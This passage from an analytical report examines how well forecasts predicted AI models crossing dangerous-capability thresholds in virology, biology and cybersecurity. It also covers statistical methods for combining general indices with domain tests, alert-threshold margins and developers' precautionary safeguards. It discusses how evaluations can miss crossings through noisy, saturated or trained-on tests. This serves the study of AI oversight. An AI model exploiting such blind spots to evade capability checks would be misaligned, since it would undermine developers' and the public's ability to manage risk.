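| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time forecasters expected too much of AI. The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant, so the experiment found no sign that AI helped people finish. The percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so chance could have affected the results a lot. Even so, a 95% interval for the AI group is about 1% to 13%, well below the median forecast of 27%.

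Some of the error came from overestimating how often novices with only internet access would succeed. Forecasters' median predictions for the two groups implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. Applying that ratio to the internet-only group's actual success rate of 6.6% gives 15%, still almost three times the AI group's actual rate. Most of the error therefore came from overestimating how much a model's knowledge helps a beginner in the lab.

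The two studies surveyed different people. One group expected AI to master written virology problems much later than it did, and the other expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. These errors suggest that a biology forecast needs at least two separate predictions, one about AI's performance on written problems and one about how much it helps novices in the laboratory. A forecaster who made both mistakes could get the date of a biology threshold roughly right by accident, because the errors shift the date in opposite directions. That would be no reason for confidence in the next forecast.

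There was a similar gap between test results and estimates of danger. In the first study, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already matched them by the time the second panel answered, but that panel's median estimate for 2028, given before it saw the laboratory results, was also 0.3%. The panels had different members, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. It does suggest that the actual score affected the second panel's estimate less than the prospect of it had affected the first panel's.

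The laboratory results changed opinions only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected that if the study were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts are much closer to the 2025 result than the original 27%, though the correction may have gone too far.

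### A biology threshold dated by a software trend

Forecasting AI Futures came closest to predicting a dangerous threshold from a general trend. The threshold was AI that could help experts develop new biological weapons, roughly the higher level in Anthropic's framework at the time. Tests of this ability were scarce and hard to interpret, so the forecast relied on METR's time horizon for software tasks.

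The calculation started with GPT-5's 50% time horizon, which was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and extended the recent trend of horizons doubling about every four months. About two doublings would bring the horizon to eight hours by April 2026. The horizon for 80% success is roughly a quarter as long, so models would need another two doublings to complete eight-hour tasks reliably, which they would reach around December 2026. The author then assumed that a model this capable could also give experts serious help with biological research, and settled on late 2026.

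The time horizon seems to have grown at least as fast as the forecast required. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, says this already looked clearly too low by early March. Yet Anthropic judged that neither Claude Mythos 5.1 nor Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its higher biology threshold. The forecast period has not quite ended, and Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold, so the forecast hasn't clearly failed. If no model crosses the threshold soon, the most likely reason will be that software skill doesn't carry over to biology as the forecast assumed. The forecast had described the time horizon as a very weak proxy at best.

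### A forecast of the index itself

On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicted that the highest score on the aggregate index, ECI, would be 169 at the end of 2026. The record in January was 154, held by Gemini 3 Pro, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year.

On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, so the forecast was already 5 points too low with seven weeks left. The error is entirely in the forecast of the index. At 15.5 points a year, 5 points is about four months of progress, which is small compared with the virology forecast's error of five years or more. It would still matter near a threshold. Someone who placed a dangerous ability at an index of 169 would have given it about even odds of appearing by the end of the year. With the illustrative errors from the previous section, a score of 174 raises those odds to about three in four.

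Almost half of the miss may have come from starting the extrapolation too late. Gemini 3 Pro set its record on 18 November 2025. Adding 15.5 points a year from that date gives 171 at the end of 2026, while starting from mid-January gives 169. The underlying trend keeps rising between records, so a forecaster who extrapolates from the day of the forecast leaves out the growth since the last record.

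Whether GPT-6 Astra had already reached Cotra's year-end figure depends on which edition of the index is used. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it an index of 166, and by November Mantell and Stewart were reporting 169. Epoch AI had adopted a new statistical method in the meantime, but that changed the scores of strong models by only about a point on average.

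Scores also differed by domain. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on the mathematics index and 164 on the software index. Its software score was lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, even though its general index was higher. Cotra's 5-point error was smaller than the 6-point gap between Astra's two domain scores, so even a perfect forecast of the general index would have left considerable doubt about either domain.

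Cotra had also given AI about an 80% chance of achieving an easier task in each of five areas by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of achieving a harder one. By mid-August, several AI systems had perfect scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra thought AI had met the harder mathematics prediction in spirit by proving new results, although it was unclear whether it could write the papers unaided. Models had also finished Pokémon games, but there was no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party or a wedding from start to finish.

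Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead of expectations and logistics roughly on schedule. The index gives a similar figure, with the record rising 20.5 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2, about a third faster than the forecast assumed. That agreement is partly luck, since Fable 5.2 was an unusually large jump and ending the calculation at GPT-6.2 Astra would give a lower rate. Practical work may be lagging behind the index again. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

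## Forecasting a threshold from evidence in its own domain

The largest errors in the past forecasts were about particular domains, such as hacking and virology, rather than general progress. A forecaster can reduce these errors by testing the domain directly. A developer can also rely less on the forecast by setting an alarm well below the threshold, or by preparing before anyone has shown that a model has crossed it.

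### Adjusting the index with domain tests

A hierarchical model estimates general ability, ability in one domain and performance on single tests together. If a domain has few tests, its estimate depends more on general ability, much as MRP in elections makes up for small local samples. Each piece of evidence gets a weight equal to its precision, which is 1 divided by its squared standard error. If the index implies a domain ability of a, with an error of σ_a, and the domain tests imply b, with an error of σ_b, the combined estimate is

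(a/σ_a² + b/σ_b²)/(1/σ_a² + 1/σ_b²)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model's index implies a hacking ability of 165, and that residuals have a standard deviation of 4 points. A hacking test puts the model at 173, with an error of 6 points. The precisions are 1/16 and 1/36, so the index gets 69% of the weight and the test 31%. The combined estimate is 167.5, with an error of 3.3 points. The table shows how the chance of a crossing changes if the threshold is 170.

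| Evidence | Estimate | Error | Chance that the model has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index alone | 165.0 | 4.0 | 11% |
| One hacking test alone | 173.0 | 6.0 | 69% |
| Index and one test | 167.5 | 3.3 | 22% |
| Index and four tests averaging 173 | 170.1 | 2.4 | 52% |
| The same, with partly shared test errors | 168.5 | 3.0 | 30% |

The fourth row assumes that the tests' errors are independent. In the last row, all four tests share 16 of the 36 units of error variance in each, perhaps because no one is defending any of the practice networks. Adding more tests of the same kind would not remove that shared error. The table also treats the threshold's position as exact. With the 6-point position error used in the earlier crossing-probability examples, the chance would be 24% with the index alone and 51% with four independent tests.

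To forecast the next model, the forecaster adds the expected rise in the index and the part of the residual likely to persist. With one test, the estimated residual is 2.5 points, rather than the 8 points from the test alone. If half of the residual usually carries over and the index is expected to rise by 5 points, the forecast for the next model is about 171.

The method needs a set of past models with both general and domain scores to estimate how large residuals usually are. The weight given to a domain test depends heavily on this estimate. If residuals had a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 4, the single hacking test would get 64% of the weight.

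### Predicting human uplift from benchmarks

Several biology thresholds concern how much a model helps people, which only a trial with people measures directly. A large trial can take months, and developers release new models faster than that. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose predicting the result from benchmark scores with a regression of the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + β_nB_n

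U is the uplift ratio, each B is a score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift associated with one more point on that benchmark. Analysts would estimate the βs from models already tested in human trials, then predict the uplift of a minor new version from its benchmark scores alone. Developers would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set level. The benchmarks would differ by domain. A biology regression might combine graduate-level exams with a test of following instructions, and a cyber regression might combine general programming with writing exploits.

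Very few trials are available for estimating the βs. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using AI on harmful tasks, and four of them give no sample size. A regression with four benchmarks and a constant would fit any five models perfectly, so its errors would be informative only with at least six. Results also vary between trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 2.1 in the trial published with its release, 1.5 in a later one and 1.32 in a third, which used a different task.

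A crude version of the regression can be checked against one later result. In one series of trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of 1.32 and Claude Opus 4.5 had an uplift of 1.97. They scored 138 and 145 on Anthropic's capability index, so a line through the two results rises by 0.09 per index point. At Claude Opus 4.6's score of 152, the line predicts an uplift of 2.6, but the measured uplift was slightly below 1.97. If each trial has the 15% error assumed in the earlier example, a miss of that size is about one standard error. The line may therefore be right, but it is far too uncertain to determine whether a model's uplift is above 2.

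The ratio also has a ceiling. If people without the model average 30 points out of 100, the uplift cannot exceed about 3.3, even if everyone with the model scores 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest 5 as an example of the smallest uplift a trial should be designed to detect, but an uplift that large could not be measured on this test.

More data would help with these problems, but not with changes in how developers train their models. Suppose that, among past models, scoring ten points higher on a biology exam went with 0.5 more uplift, because general improvement raised both. If a developer then trains a model on exam-style questions and its score rises by 20 points, the regression predicts 1.0 more uplift, though the model may be hardly any more useful in a laboratory. Underestimating uplift is more dangerous. A developer might train a model to guide beginners patiently through practical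 work, which could raise uplift without changing any exam score. A rule that starts a trial only when predicted uplift is high would miss that model. Some spot checks therefore have to be scheduled or chosen at random, whatever the regression predicts.

The trials have to use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues would want a stand-in task to predict results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 before anyone used it to predict results on less similar tasks. At an R² of 0.25, the typical prediction error is only 13% smaller than it would be from always predicting the average, which is a low standard for deciding whether a model is just above or just below a threshold.

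### Separate scales for biology and chemistry

Instead of predicting a domain from general scores, testers can build a scale for it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, gave 12 commercial models 1,938 multiple-choice questions in biology and 1,835 in chemistry. They estimated a separate ability, θ, for each subject. The chance of a correct answer to a question of difficulty b is

0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

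The 0.25 is the chance of guessing right among four options. Ability is measured in logits, the units of log-odds. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and a model one logit above that difficulty has an 80% chance. With so many questions, the standard errors are only 0.09 to 0.16 logits.

The two subjects can move in opposite directions.

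| Model | Biology (logits) | Chemistry (logits) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.59 | 1.21 | 1.40 |

Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, the biology score fell by 1.1 logits and the chemistry score rose by 1.2, while the average hardly changed. Both changes are at least five times their standard errors, but a forecaster following the average would have missed them.

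The fall in biology may not reflect a loss of knowledge, because Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a wrong answer. In a separate test of how models resist harmful requests, about 79% of Opus 4.8's turns were empty, apparently because a filter had blocked them. If the same filter blocked some biology questions, the scale measured the performance of the filtered public service rather than the model's knowledge. OpenAI avoids this problem in its own threshold tests by counting refusals as successes. On one of its biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or deflected 30% of the questions, and counting those as wrong answers would have looked like a drop in ability.

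The small standard errors also don't show that the questions measure dangerous capabilities. Most of the questions cover ordinary science, and only 304 of the 3,773 concern specific hazards, with 265 in chemistry and 39 in biology. Ranking the models on the hazard questions alone gives nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, but that check mostly covers chemistry. The questions are public, so developers may have trained on them. Nobody has worked out which score in logits corresponds to any company's threshold, so the scale can show that a model has improved in chemistry but not how close it is to a threshold.

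### How early a warning has to come

An early-warning test triggers an alarm at a level below the real threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these levels alert thresholds. They should flag a model that may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the safety buffer too small.

The framework doesn't say how large the buffer should be, but a simple calculation gives a minimum. Suppose a model is just below the alert level when the developer tests it. The developer won't find out that its models have passed that level until the next test, and must then finish the safeguards. If ability in the domain rises by r points a year, the time between tests is T years and the safeguards take B years, the alert has to be at least

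r × (T + B)

points below the threshold. Measurement error adds to this. With a test error of 3 points, a developer that wants 95% confidence of not reading a model as safer than it is needs about 5 points more.

The table gives the margin before that addition. Anthropic's method for finding jailbreaks took about seven and a half months to develop, so two of the columns use that figure.

| Progress in the domain | Tests every 6 months, 7.5 months to build | Tests every 3 months, 7.5 months to build | Tests every 3 months, 1 month to build |
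|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 7.9 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 14 points a year | 15.8 | 12.3 | 4.7 |
| 28 points a year | 31.5 | 24.5 | 9.3 |

Testing twice as often helps less than having safeguards almost ready. If scores rise 14 points a year, going from two tests a year to four saves 3.5 points, while cutting the time needed to build safeguards to a month saves another 7.6.

A margin based on steady progress can still be too small if one model improves much faster than the trend. Claude Mythos Preview came two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 9 points higher on Anthropic's index. Steady progress at 14 points a year would have added 2.3 points in that time. Testing every new model before anyone uses it would detect such a jump but would not leave the months needed to build safeguards.

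Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, a developer repeats its full evaluation at least every six months, and also for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the example in Anthropic's policy, it grows ninefold in an ordinary year. At that rate, fourfold growth would take 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. If progress were twice as fast, fourfold growth would take 3.8 months, and the compute rule would trigger earlier testing even if no one had noticed the acceleration.

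The template also requires the developer to stop improving its leading models if it can't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting the evaluation. Stopping shortens the building time in the formula, because the developer's models don't improve while it catches up. At 14 points a year with tests every six months, the margin falls from 15.8 points to about 8. In exchange for the smaller margin, the developer has to accept a pause, like the one OpenAI went through in August 2026, while its competitors' models keep improving.

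The drawback of a wide margin is that a model reaches the alert level while well short of the threshold. Google's framework then allows the company to raise the alert level if it judges that the model is still far from the threshold and the risk is acceptable. Raising it is sensible when new evidence shows that the test was too easy, but a developer that did so every time a model reached the level would have no margin left.

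### Planning for the next model to cross

A developer can also assume that its next model will cross the threshold. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) announced that the company was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. OpenAI based this on the jump in its models' capture-the-flag score to 76% in November, and expected that trajectory to continue. The model that scored 76% had not reached High. When OpenAI released it, the company expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future", and it repeated that forecast for the next model, GPT-5.2-Codex.

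On 5 February 2026, 57 days after the December statement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first launch that the company was treating as High in cyber. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's "canary thresholds", which the company considers necessary but not sufficient for High. These cover finding and exploiting flaws, doing so consistently, and carrying out whole attacks on practice networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

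GPT-5.3-Codex improved on GPT-5.2-Codex mainly on the practice networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from 8. It did no better on the professional capture-the-flag exercises, whose score OpenAI had cited in December. OpenAI's forecast was right about the timing, but someone who had waited for the capture-the-flag score to rise would not have anticipated the decision.

Planning ahead was useful because the safeguards took months of work across several teams. They also burden legitimate users. OpenAI sends some risky requests to a weaker model, and people who often use the most sensitive functions must prove their identity to keep access.

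Whether early safeguards are justified depends on how bad a missed crossing would be compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, a developer should apply the safeguards to any model with more than a 5% chance of crossing. If the developer starts a year too early and releases a model every two months, it will have six false alarms. At the same ratio, these are justified if acting early prevents a miss that otherwise had at least a 32% chance of happening. The ratio is invented, but it is widely accepted that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives the same reason in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) for testing more models than may be necessary.

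The argument is weaker when the safeguards are very expensive. A developer can monitor accounts on a model that turns out not to need it, but would find it much harder to protect every model against theft by a government, or to halt training each time a model could conceivably cross the threshold. Assuming that the next model will cross the threshold also does not show when a model will reach the level after that, so a company following the European code would still have to forecast that date.

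### Few tests, noisy and soon saturated

The main objection to domain evidence is that the tests are too poor to rely on. In OpenAI's cyber tests, for example, the capture-the-flag exercises follow scripted routes, the test of consistency covers only web applications, and the practice networks have no defenders. A model passes a practice-network scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with a 4% chance of success per attempt will pass about half the time.

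With 15 scenarios, chance could also explain much of the gap between the models. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that it had passed. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The one new failure may not count, because OpenAI had fixed an unintended weakness in that scenario between the two tests. Leaving it out reduces the figure to 6%. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks. GPT-5.2 Thinking had succeeded in 100%, though in different software.

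Whether a model scores above or below experts in biology can depend on the test. Every model that OpenAI compared in February scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about published laboratory procedures, but above the median expert on a test of virology troubleshooting.

Saturation makes a test less informative just as models become more dangerous. If luck on individual tasks is the only source of error counted, a test with 100 tasks and a slope of 0.2 per index point measures a model's ability to within about 1 point at a score of 50%, 2.3 points at 95%, and 5 points at 99%. In a hierarchical statistical model, the test's precision at 95% is about a fifth of its precision at 50%, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth.

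These are good reasons to combine domain tests with the average. In the hacking example, the forecast from one test alone gave a 69% chance of a crossing, and adding the index lowered it to 22%. The average also helps developers decide which models to test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends general benchmarks as early indicators because developers can run them within days and they may catch jumps that specialised tests miss. But it warns that extrapolating from benchmarks becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small improvement might matter a lot.

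Adding general benchmarks can't make up for missing domain tests. If residuals have a standard deviation of 4 points, even a perfectly measured index leaves an error of 4 points in the estimate of hacking ability. Adding one mediocre hacking test, with an error of 6 points, reduces the error in the estimate to 3.3 points. As that test saturates, the error rises back towards 4 points and the estimate returns to what the index alone implies. The developer then has to write harder tests or widen its safety margin.
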